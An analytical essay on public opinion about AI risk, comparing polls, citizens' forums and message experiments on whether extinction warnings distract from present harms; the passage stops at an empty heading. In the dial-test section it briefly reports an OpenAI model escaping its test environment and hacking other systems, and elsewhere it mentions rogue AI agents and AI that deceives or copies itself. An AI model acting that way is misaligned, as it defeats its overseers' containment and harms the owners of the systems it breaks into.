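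This ordering partly reflects what people believe will happen. Deepfakes already exist, and only 7% of respondents were unconcerned about them. For extinction, 38% were unconcerned and 18% were unsure, presumably often because they doubted it would happen. A rating of concern combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it seems, and extinction would rank higher if people rated only how bad it would be. The rating also doesn't measure how much effort people think a danger deserves. Most people don't worry much about nuclear power stations, for example, but they would object if the government stopped inspecting them.

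The decline of human oversight, which ranked second, could refer to everyday mistakes or to catastrophe, like the calls for human control in the 2023 wiki-survey. AP-NORC's question about government priorities has the same ambiguity. According to Ortutay and Sanders, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said this about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents could have rated everything as very important but didn't, so the ratings are some evidence of their priorities, though not of whether they would choose human control or jobs if they could have only one.

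In The Argument's poll, voters who thought AI was likely to end humanity were hardly more inclined than others to treat it as a leading political issue. When voters named their top two issues, only 6% included AI. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not include AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did. Roughly one in fourteen of the 27% who expected extinction therefore put AI in their top two, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. The percentages are rounded, so the true difference could be somewhat larger or could disappear.

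The poll's title overstates the result by saying that these voters "don't care". Respondents could name only two issues, so someone who cares a great deal about AI may still have chosen the cost of living and healthcare. They may also expect extinction only in the distant future, or doubt that any politician could prevent it. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worried that this would take a crisis.

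An AI risk can also rank low among all political issues but high among AI risks. In the 2025 Swiss survey, preventing dangerous AI was a policy priority for more than twice as many people as preventing unemployment. In the American ratings, unemployment ranked above dangerous AI. The Swiss question was about what policy should do, and people may reasonably want the state to guard against a disaster they don't expect, while worrying more about losing their own jobs.

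### Which changes are real

Comparing differently worded polls can create a false trend or hide a real one. Our World in Data notes that long-running, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare. The most useful American evidence comes from questions that Quinnipiac and YouGov have repeated. Quinnipiac's figures for March 2026 appear in Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's own trend tables (2026).

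| Repeated question | First result | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Fears that AI will make own job obsolete (Quinnipiac) | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) |
| Knows a great deal or a good amount about AI (Quinnipiac) | 47% (April 2025) | 45% (March 2026) |
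| Workers concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI (YouGov) | 35% (July 2023) | 36% (March to April 2026) |
| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April 2023) | 45% (March to April 2026) |

Americans became much more pessimistic about AI between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, but they did not feel better informed. In deliberative forums, by contrast, participants' knowledge rose and their opinion of AI usually improved. Most of the shift in the polls had happened by March 2026. Quinnipiac's September poll came after warnings about rogue AI agents, but the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good had barely changed since the spring.

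Quinnipiac found a clear rise in workers' fear for their own jobs, but YouGov found little change, with 34% to 35% concerned in four surveys from 2023 to 2025 and a similar share in 2026. YouGov's question also covers cuts to hours and pay, so its figure would not show whether some workers have moved from fearing a pay cut to fearing they will lose their job. That shift might explain the difference, though this is a guess. The two pollsters' only shared finding is that far more people expect AI to destroy jobs in general than expect it to take theirs.

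Whether concern about extinction has grown depends on the starting point. YouGov (2023) recorded 43% of respondents as concerned in November 2023. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36% of 1,110 adults were concerned in late 2024, in a survey with matching wording. Concern rose nine points between that survey and the spring of 2026, too much to be sampling error, but it was no different from its level in April 2023. In the 2024 survey, concern was higher, at 49%, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. These people rated their own knowledge and may have been alarmed before they started reading, so this isn't evidence that learning about AI causes fear of extinction. It does count against the idea that the fear is found mainly among people who know nothing about AI.

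The national figures also average over a political split. In 2023, concern about AI ending humanity was about equally common among liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%), which is unusual in American politics. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Unless moderates had become less worried, the national figure must also have risen. Other September polls show the same divide. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called its risks very serious. Ortutay and Sanders note that President Trump had pushed back against slowing AI, which may have influenced his supporters, but nearly all of the change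 in concern about extinction since 2023 was among liberals.

None of the repeated questions in the table is about slowing AI, so the evidence that support for slowing has grown comes from the darker general mood and from comparisons between different questions, which are unreliable. In 2023, between 33% and 72% of respondents wanted slower development, depending on the pollster. In 2026, 77% told Quinnipiac they wanted to slow or stop it, which is only slightly above the highest 2023 figure. It is well established that a majority wants slower development, and likely but unproven that this majority has grown.

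### Outside the United States

Australians have also become more negative about AI. In 2024 and 2026, the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, asked whether the potential benefits of AI to society outweigh the potential risks. Its *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the share who thought the benefits were greater fell from 45% to 34%, while the share who thought the risks were greater rose from 52% to 64%. The pattern was similar across age groups and levels of education and income. Because the wording stayed the same, this is a better measure of change than most American comparisons. But the question doesn't distinguish between risks, and the institute's commentary mentions job losses and deepfakes, not extinction.

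Concern about AI varies by country. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West". It fits the results of Meta's forums, where participants in Nigeria, India and Turkey were far more favourable to AI than those in the United States. A comparison between countries can't show that using AI makes people afraid, because rich countries also have more office jobs that AI could replace, and their citizens may have more to lose from a disruption.

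The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues cover more countries than most polls, but their samples aren't representative of any country. The ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, an average of 16 per country. The organization recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67% were under 35. Participants can write their own views and vote on those of others, so the exercise is closer to a wiki-survey than to an ordinary poll.

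That round covered AI in democracy, not extinction, but it tested how much power people would hand over. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions for them and only 8.4% wanted another human to do so, which suggests that most participants objected to giving up the decision at all. About half preferred to decide for themselves with an AI that helped them understand the issues. However, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, so for some of these people, the wish to keep humans in charge has little to do with confidence in their current representatives.

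## 2025 and 2026: experiments on what hearing about extinction does to other concerns

Most forums left extinction off their agendas, and most pollsters asked about it separately from other worries, so neither method shows how hearing a serious warning about extinction affects people's concern about jobs, privacy or bias. Some critics expect that concern to fall. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and the civil society groups that objected to the Bletchley summit made a similar complaint. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

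### The distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis is that hearing about extinction lowers people's concern about present harms, or lowers their support for acting on them. To test it, researchers can randomly choose who hears about extinction, then ask everyone the same questions about present harms:

**Distraction effect = average concern about present harms among people who heard about extinction − average among people who did not**

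A clearly negative result, repeated in a second sample, would confirm the first half of the hypothesis. To test the second half, researchers would measure support for a particular policy, such as a law against biased hiring software, instead of concern. A result near zero counts against the hypothesis only if the study was large enough to detect a meaningful fall.

A change in ranking isn't enough to show that hearing about extinction distracts people from other concerns. Suppose a teacher rates her concern about deepfakes at 8 out of 10 and her concern about extinction at 5. After watching a documentary, she rates extinction at 9. Extinction now ranks above deepfakes, but she is as worried about deepfakes as before. The documentary has distracted her only if her rating for deepfakes drops, or if she stops supporting a law on deepfakes that she would otherwise have backed.

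Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms often have institutions in mind as well as individuals. A minister who spends the autumn preparing a summit on frontier AI has less time for a bill on automated hiring, even if no voter's opinion has changed. Experiments on members of the public can't test for this effect on institutions.

### What five headlines did

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific. Random assignment makes comparisons between the groups valid, even though Prolific's members aren't representative of either country.

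Participants read five headlines, with opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated whether AI would cause or be capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

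| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
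| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

(The adjustment allows for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested, which was 69 across the three studies.)

The headlines made people take existential risk somewhat more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are also increases, although only one is statistically significant. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which just missed significance and is the article's best evidence for distraction. The third study, which had more participants, did not reproduce the fall. Its p-value implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large fall is unlikely. In the second study, the people who rated the impact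 of immediate harms lower also tended, if anything, to rate those harms as more likely, which does not fit well with distraction.

The results are fairly strong evidence against the first half of the hypothesis, but they provide little evidence about the second. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition on responsible AI development, whether people signed one, and support for AI policies, but the article's main text gives no results for these outcomes.

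Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. In a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes summarised this as people consistently prioritising current threats "over sci-fi doom", but judging a harm more likely is different from giving it priority. When participants rated how significant each outcome would be if it occurred, existential and immediate risks scored about the same. This is puzzling, since one would expect human extinction to score higher than biased software. Perhaps many people already rated the immediate harms near the top of the scale, or did not take the existential outcomes literally.

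### From headlines to days of discussion

Participants spent a few minutes reading five headlines and gave their opinions straight afterwards, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasted until the next day. They also read alone, and nobody challenged the headlines or asked what they meant. An hour with experts who disagree could raise concern about extinction much more than a headline does, or reduce it.

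A forum's schedule could also displace present harms, and no headline experiment would detect this. An assembly has a fixed number of days. If organisers give an afternoon to superintelligence, members lose an afternoon on work or privacy, and they may make fewer recommendations on those subjects even though every member cares about them as much as before. Time spent on existing applications could likewise displace catastrophic risk, as may have happened in the forums in Belgium and Switzerland.

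A deliberative poll could test this directly. Organisers already assign participants to small groups at random, so they could give half the groups a session on catastrophic risk and the other half an equally long session on another topic, then compare the two halves' answers about jobs, privacy and bias. None of the forums described so far did this.

### An evening at Harvard

The closest thing to such a test, though much weaker, is a public event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which about 180 people attended at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the book's co-author and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, including that language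 models may be better placed to understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) anonymously surveyed the audience before and after the event. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers were matched, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The share who strongly agreed with the May 2023 extinction statement rose from 73% to 85%. Total agreement rose only from 93% to 96%, but it had little room to grow.

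People who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up. They also gained the most confidence in their answers. The experts' fall is based on only two people, too few to read much into. Participants rated their familiarity only at the end, when someone impressed by how much Soares knew might have described themselves as knowing "a little".

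The audience was hardly a sample of ordinary citizens, since its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Their median estimate before Soares spoke was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The Harvard setting doesn't explain the difference, as about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed with the extinction statement.

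The study had no control group. The news can't have changed much in the hour between the surveys, so ordinary drift in opinion is a smaller problem than in a forum lasting several weeks. But people who had just listened to Soares may have felt they were expected to give a higher number. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some left early because they were unconvinced, the matched sample overstates the effect. The two men on stage also wrote the study. Comparing the results with those from a similar evening led by a sceptic would show how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from hearing anybody make a confident case.

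The survey had no questions about present harms, so it can't show whether hearing about extinction distracts people from them. It does suggest that an hour of argument and questions can raise fear of extinction among people willing to listen, and that the effect is smaller among those who have heard the arguments before.

### The case against leading with extinction

Talking about extinction may not persuade anyone to act, which gives campaigners a different reason to avoid it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three colleagues, makes this argument most fully. They take the danger of extinction seriously and want regulation strong enough to prevent it.

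Their message test used maximum difference scaling. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. The full set of 18 had three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Like wiki-survey scores, the results are relative, so even the winning message might not get anyone to write to a politician.

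Jobs and children ranked highest overall and existential risk lowest, but contrary to the abstract, this order did not hold in every demographic group. Existential risk ranked second-to-last in some groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while the themes that people tended to find least persuasive included existential risk and two present harms, inequality and mental health, so the results do not divide neatly between catastrophe and present harms. One message lowered the mental health average: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme averaged zero, meaning that people chose the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. An average of zero is weak support for the paper's advice to campaign on mental health.

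The Seismic Foundation's own polling is better evidence of what worries people. In June 2025 the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Sixty per cent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about a child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. As an issue, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs rarely connected the danger to their own job with politics, and often saw retraining as their responsibility. Even the most effective theme in the message test may therefore lead to less action than its score suggests.

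Trippenbach and colleagues infer from other research that extinction messages fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI. Avoidance of death fits their results poorly, because weapons of mass destruction are also a reminder of death, and so are the stories of children's suicides that prompted far more internet searches than AI extinction did. The lack of personal connection fits better, because people can easily picture a lonely teenager talking to a chatbot, while a takeover by superintelligence has no obvious connection to their daily lives.

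Their political strategy also depends on regulators being able to use powers won over present harms against catastrophic risks later. Public anger about a suicide linked to a chatbot, for example, might lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could later be applied to catastrophic risks. They concede that the campaign might instead end with an age limit on chatbots. Even a substantial law would need extending, because an auditor who can tell whether a companion app manipulates teenagers may not know how to test whether a model can help build a biological weapon.

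### A randomised trial in Britain

A newer experiment produced a different ranking of the messages. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a preregistered trial that Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran in March 2026. The Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, relationship harms 38 and human extinction 14.

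A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab scaled the index to the most effective harm. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act, and the gap between 14 and 100 could represent a large or modest difference in behaviour. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But the essay doesn't report how signing varied with what people had read, so it doesn't show whether reading about extinction left people less willing to sign.

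Jobs did best in the American test and only moderately well in the British one. The countries may differ, but the American test also had no environmental theme. How well jobs seem to mobilise people therefore depends partly on which other themes were tested.

The essay also compares a march in London with a petition against a data centre in Pennsylvania. About 300 people joined the march in February 2026, which organisers called the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on AI's risks. The petition collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. These numbers aren't comparable, because signing a petition takes far less time than marching. The march also wasn't only about extinction. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, half the marchers came with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms.

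The essay reports that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, and attributes the finding to the Seismic Foundation. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same Seismic report, among others, but say that this concern has held steady at around 60%. Until someone reconciles the two figures, neither is good evidence that warnings about extinction are wearing people out.

### How concern can rise without displacing anything or producing action

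Messages about extinction can raise concern about extinction without reducing other concerns or prompting action, because these are three different outcomes. In a hypothetical experiment, 1,000 people read about extinction and 1,000 don't. Concern about extinction averages 2.8 out of 5 among the readers and 2.5 among the others. Concern about privacy averages 4.0 in both groups, and 30 people in each group write to a politician.

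People also have understandable reasons to worry but not act. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which reports five studies in the United States and China, participants thought that preventing extinction deserved much greater resources, but the median American put the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, at only 5%. Someone might hold both views and leave the matter to the government. A data centre, by contrast, is planned for a particular site, and residents can object at a planning hearing and ask the council to refuse it. Social Change Lab had planned its research around the gap between passive concern and active participation, which its Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, called a "mobilization gap".

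The claim that extinction messages don't produce action is the least certain of the three. A message can rank last among several and still work better than no message, and the tests covered the general public, not people with power. ControlAI, a campaign group, has put extinction at the centre of its briefings for British politicians since December 2024. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the group reported by May 2026 that 125 parliamentarians from several parties had signed a statement calling for binding regulation and recognising superintelligence as an extinction risk. There was no comparison group of politicians who heard about jobs instead, and signing a statement is easy, but it is still a kind of action that nobody would have predicted from the message tests.

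Discussion may also help. *How the People's Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026), from the British climate centre CAST, reports on screenings of a 50-minute film about climate and nature, usually followed by an audience discussion. The share extremely worried about climate change rose from 68% to 83%. Of those surveyed within 80 minutes of the start, 59% intended to contact a politician, compared with 74% of those surveyed after more than two hours. Keener people probably stayed longer, so the extra time may not have caused the difference. People who intended to contact a politician also may not have done so.

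Campaigners may not have to choose between the subjects. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a sequence that worked with all four groups. It starts with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, moves to a recent case in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ends with future catastrophes. The case gives listeners a real event to connect with the idea of losing control, which Trippenbach and colleagues thought extinction messages lacked. Focus groups are too small to measure how much the order matters, and a favourable reaction on the dial may not translate into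 a vote.

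## Why forums and polls give different answers

Most American adults tell pollsters they are concerned about AI threatening human survival, yet the recommendations from deliberative forums hardly mention extinction. The main reason is that organisers seldom ask about it. That can't be the whole explanation, because members of some citizens' assemblies chose their own subjects and still left extinction out. Speakers may have steered these members away from catastrophe, or the members may have preferred problems they could picture and the organisers could act on. Most of the forums also took place before Americans became more pessimistic about AI, and some participants may have worried less about extinction once they had learned more.

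### Twelve forums compared

The table includes the 2023 wiki-survey, although its participants did not deliberate. "No" in the fourth column means the organisers published no proposal or session on catastrophic risk.

| Date | Convenor and subject | People | Catastrophic risk on the agenda? | Could participants choose a halt or ban? | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June and September 2022 | Norwegian researchers, AI in public services | 118 | No | They could oppose three uses | More support for all three uses |
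| June 2023 | Collective Intelligence Project for OpenAI, wiki-survey | 1,000 | Yes, in some statements | No, moderators removed the proposal | Oversight first, advanced AI sixth of 15 categories |
| October 2023 | Meta, chatbots | 1,545 | No | No | Consent and disclosure |
| October to November 2023 | Connected by Data, People's Panel | 11 | Indirectly, through a government summit | They could have written one | Citizen involvement, training, transparency |
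| February to April 2024 | Belgian EU presidency, AI in Europe | 60 | No | They could have written one | Work, education, investment, treaties on AI ethics |
| March 2024 | Taiwan's digital ministry, false information | 447 | No | Only a suspension of products that breach standards | 83.5% support for suspension |
| October 2024 | Meta, AI agents | 887 | No | No | Users to choose what agents remember |
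| October 2025 | Stanford, Colorado's AI law | 202 nationally, 52 in Colorado | No | No | Views on rules for automated decisions |
| November 2025 | EPFL AI Center, Swiss assembly | 40 | Only in the survey beforehand | They could have written one | A federal AI office, education, help for workers |
| November 2025 | Six companies, AI agents | 503 | No | No | Approval before an agent acts |
| November 2025 | Meta, AI wearables | 550 | No | No | User control over recording |
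| Autumn 2026 | European Commission, democracy | About 150 | No | They could have written one | Lifelong learning, critical thinking |

### Organisers rarely asked

In seven of the twelve forums, the organisers wrote every proposal, and none of the published ones concerned catastrophic risk, so participants could not say how high a priority it should be. When organisers did ask, people took it seriously but did not put it first. Advanced AI ranked in the upper half of the wiki-survey's categories, and in a survey before the Swiss assembly, about 40% of respondents chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI as one of their two policy priorities.

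A topic's absence from one event can also keep it out of the next. In July 2025 the Royal Academy of Engineering, a fellowship of leading British engineers, held the last of five public summits on AI in London. The Academy's *People's AI Stewardship Summit* (2025) records that the event covered health and transport. At the end of the day, staff put up eight statements based on what they had heard at the four earlier summits, and each participant got five stickers to vote for the most important or exciting. Support for human decisions instead of replacement of them won with 52 votes, followed by AI that reduces inequality (42) and AI that can explain itself (36). Nobody could vote for a statement about catastrophe because there wasn't one, perhaps because the subject had not come up at the earlier summits or because staff hadn't thought it common enough to include.

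But organisers' agendas don't explain why the People's Panel and the Belgian and Swiss assemblies recommended nothing on extinction, since their members wrote their own recommendations.

### Speakers can steer a forum

The first summit in the Royal Academy of Engineering's series took place in Belfast on 5 March 2024. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, opened it by explaining what AI safety might mean. She talked about biased image generators, misinformation and the environmental impact of training models, and showed a fabricated photograph of Donald Trump being arrested. The Academy's *Peoples AI Stewardship Summit* (2024) reports that she then said stories of existential risk were sensationalised and belonged in "the realm of science fiction".

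She meant stories that AI carries an existential risk and will one day make its own decisions and take over. She does not appear to have been talking about people using AI to build weapons or attack power grids, so participants heard her dismiss loss of control but not catastrophic misuse. The account is a scribe's paraphrase, so she may have put it more cautiously. It mentions no speaker who disagreed with her.

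Participants then wrote down their hopes and fears and made collages of a positive future with AI, in which they called for a strong watchdog, global regulation and a public vote on AI rules. The scribe described the collages but not the fears, so we can't tell whether anyone had written "extinction". Next, three professionals who work with AI told the room they were pleased that the discussion had not gone down a "terminator path", which probably discouraged anyone who still wanted to raise the subject. The Academy doesn't report surveying participants before Aitken spoke, so we can't measure how much she influenced them.

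Steering of this kind is common in forums on other subjects. Newig's *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?* reviews 92 empirical studies of assemblies and similar bodies and finds substantial evidence that experts influence what members recommend. Experts can define the problem, members may defer to their authority, and organisers and facilitators affect which points get attention. The influence is strongest when time is short, the subject is highly technical, or organisers choose experts from a narrow range or don't explain their choice. Newig does not consider all such influence improper. Members who have plenty of time, competing experts and neutral facilitators consistently show that they can reinterpret what experts tell them and reach their own judgement.

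By these criteria, a one-day event on AI with a single opening speaker is especially vulnerable, while the Belgian panel's three weekends gave members more protection. But extra time mainly helps members question the arguments they hear, and does much less to make up for an argument that no expert presents.

A briefing by people who campaign against catastrophic risk would raise the same problem. Kestin and Soares found that after Soares's talk at Harvard in March 2026, newcomers gave higher estimates of the danger, and their confidence in those estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. If an assembly opened with the same talk and then voted to ban superintelligence, critics could fairly object that the speaker had supplied the conclusion. Kestin put counterarguments to Soares, which helped, but hearing objections from a moderator is not the same as hearing them from an expert who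 believes them.

### What people can picture and organisers can use

Most people don't think of extinction first, even when nobody sets an agenda. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, 57% of Americans rated the risks of AI for society as high. When Pew asked people to explain their ratings in their own words, those who rated AI negatively most often said that it erodes human abilities and connections. The Swiss assembly expressed a similar worry when it urged people to keep human friends. Forums and polls therefore differ on extinction largely because pollsters name the danger first, and a poll that doesn't name it can produce the same answers as a forum.

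Assemblies also have to turn worries into a short list of proposals. The Swiss organisers asked for operational objectives, and members kept at most two proposals for society and two for policymakers on each of their five final issues. A member who feared uncontrollable AI would have had to propose something Swiss institutions could do about it, then persuade others that it deserved one of about 20 places. If uncontrollable AI had ranked sixth among the issues, the proposals might not have mentioned it. In the wiki-survey, the Collective Intelligence Project made practicality an explicit condition and removed statements it could not act on.

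Participants do sometimes ask for things their convenors cannot deliver, however. The People's Panel wanted a global governing body, the Belgian panel wanted treaties on AI ethics, and one hope in Belfast was a three-day working week. The Belgian members cited treaties on nuclear weapons and landmines as models, so they could easily have imagined a treaty on dangerous AI. They probably lacked a clear picture of the danger it would prevent, since the organisers had introduced them to AI through demonstrations of existing products.

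### Who takes part

*The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) disputes the common claim that assemblies represent the wider population, citing small samples, biased population lists, low acceptance rates and the effects of working in a group. The Swiss assembly illustrates several of these problems. In the initial survey, 11.2% of those who stated their political position placed themselves on the right (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10). The share was 6.8% among people willing to attend for four days, and the lottery raised it to only 8.1% in the final group.

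Self-selection could explain why participants didn't bring up extinction only if volunteers worry less about it than people who stay at home. The EPFL AI Center could check this, because the volunteers had answered the same question about uncontrollable AI as everyone else. Its report compares the volunteers with other respondents on canton, education and politics, but not on how worried they were.

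Group work makes an assembly's conclusions even less certain than its size suggests. In the Swiss assembly of 40 people, five working groups each took one issue, so about eight people developed the objectives for each. One persuasive member could have changed a group's direction, and a second assembly chosen in the same way might have produced noticeably different objectives.

### Rising alarm and learning

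Americans became much more pessimistic about AI after the spring of 2025, and seven of the twelve forums took place before then. But the five later forums said no more about catastrophe than the earlier ones, which suggests that timing isn't the main reason for the silence. Concern about extinction in particular was also about as common in April 2023 as in the spring of 2026.

Still, only the European panel met after the warnings about rogue AI agents in 2026, and its subject was democracy in general. A forum on AI held now might go differently. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced a second Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, with more companies and a broader scope. It would test whether views have changed only if the organisers put catastrophic risk on the agenda.

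The effect of learning is harder to judge. Participants in Meta's forums and in the Swiss assembly left with a more favourable view of AI, and the Belgian panel became less worried about its development. But none of the organisers has published answers to a question about extinction from before and after a forum. Kestin and Soares did ask such a question at Harvard and found that fear rose, though the audience had chosen to hear about the danger. A more favourable view of AI is also compatible with greater fear of catastrophe, because someone who learns how capable AI is may expect both better medicine and more dangerous weapons. In Taiwan, the share of participants who saw positive effects on daily life increased, and so did the share who saw negative effects.

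### Why silence and agreement are both weak evidence

When organisers write all the proposals and leave out extinction, the final report will not mention it, however worried the participants are, so the omission is no evidence about their concern.

When members write their own proposals, a report that omits extinction is only weak evidence that they aren't very worried about it. Suppose, for illustration, that assemblies whose members are very worried leave extinction out of their reports 60% of the time, because they run out of time or can't think of a workable proposal, and that other assemblies leave it out 90% of the time. If the two kinds of assembly are equally likely at the outset, a report that omits extinction lowers the chance that the assembly's members are very worried from 50% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9) = 40%.

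Agreement in a poll is just as hard to interpret. In an invented town of 100 people, 20 consider extinction one of the most important dangers of AI. A pollster asks everyone whether they are concerned about extinction, and 19 of those 20 say yes, as do 54 of the other 80. The result is 73% concerned, the same as in the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, but only about a quarter of the 73 consider extinction one of the most important dangers. In a second town of 100, 60 people do. Of these, 57 say they are concerned, as do 16 of the other 40, so the result is again 73%. The pollster can't tell the towns apart without asking people to choose which dangers matter most.

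### How experts rank the risks

AI specialists who have to choose between risks don't put loss of control far ahead either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

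The researchers asked the experts which three of 24 risks they were most concerned about over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). The loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6% with dangerous capabilities, a category that includes AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves. If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have got 12.5%. The margin of error is at least 5 points, so the order of these five is uncertain.

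The public's rankings are fairly similar. Swiss respondents worried most about hacking and other malicious uses, then about deepfakes and disinformation. Americans in YouGov's 2026 survey also put deepfakes at or near the top. The clearest disagreement is about relying too much on AI. The highest-scoring statement in the 2023 wiki-survey was about this, but the experts ranked overreliance and unsafe use eighth among their concerns and 20th for severity.

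The experts' answers cover only the period to 2030, which limits the comparison. An expert who expects superintelligence in 2035 would have no reason to choose it, whereas YouGov's question about the end of the human race had no deadline. Saeri and colleagues also defined catastrophe broadly: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% if governments and companies carried on as they were, and the chance was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. A wave of fraud could count as a catastrophe if it cost enough, so these figures are not estimates of extinction risk. The researchers also warn that experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

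Even so, specialists in the study who faced a similar choice also ranked misuse and false information highly. This counts against the idea that citizens do so because they know too little about AI.

### A test that could settle the question

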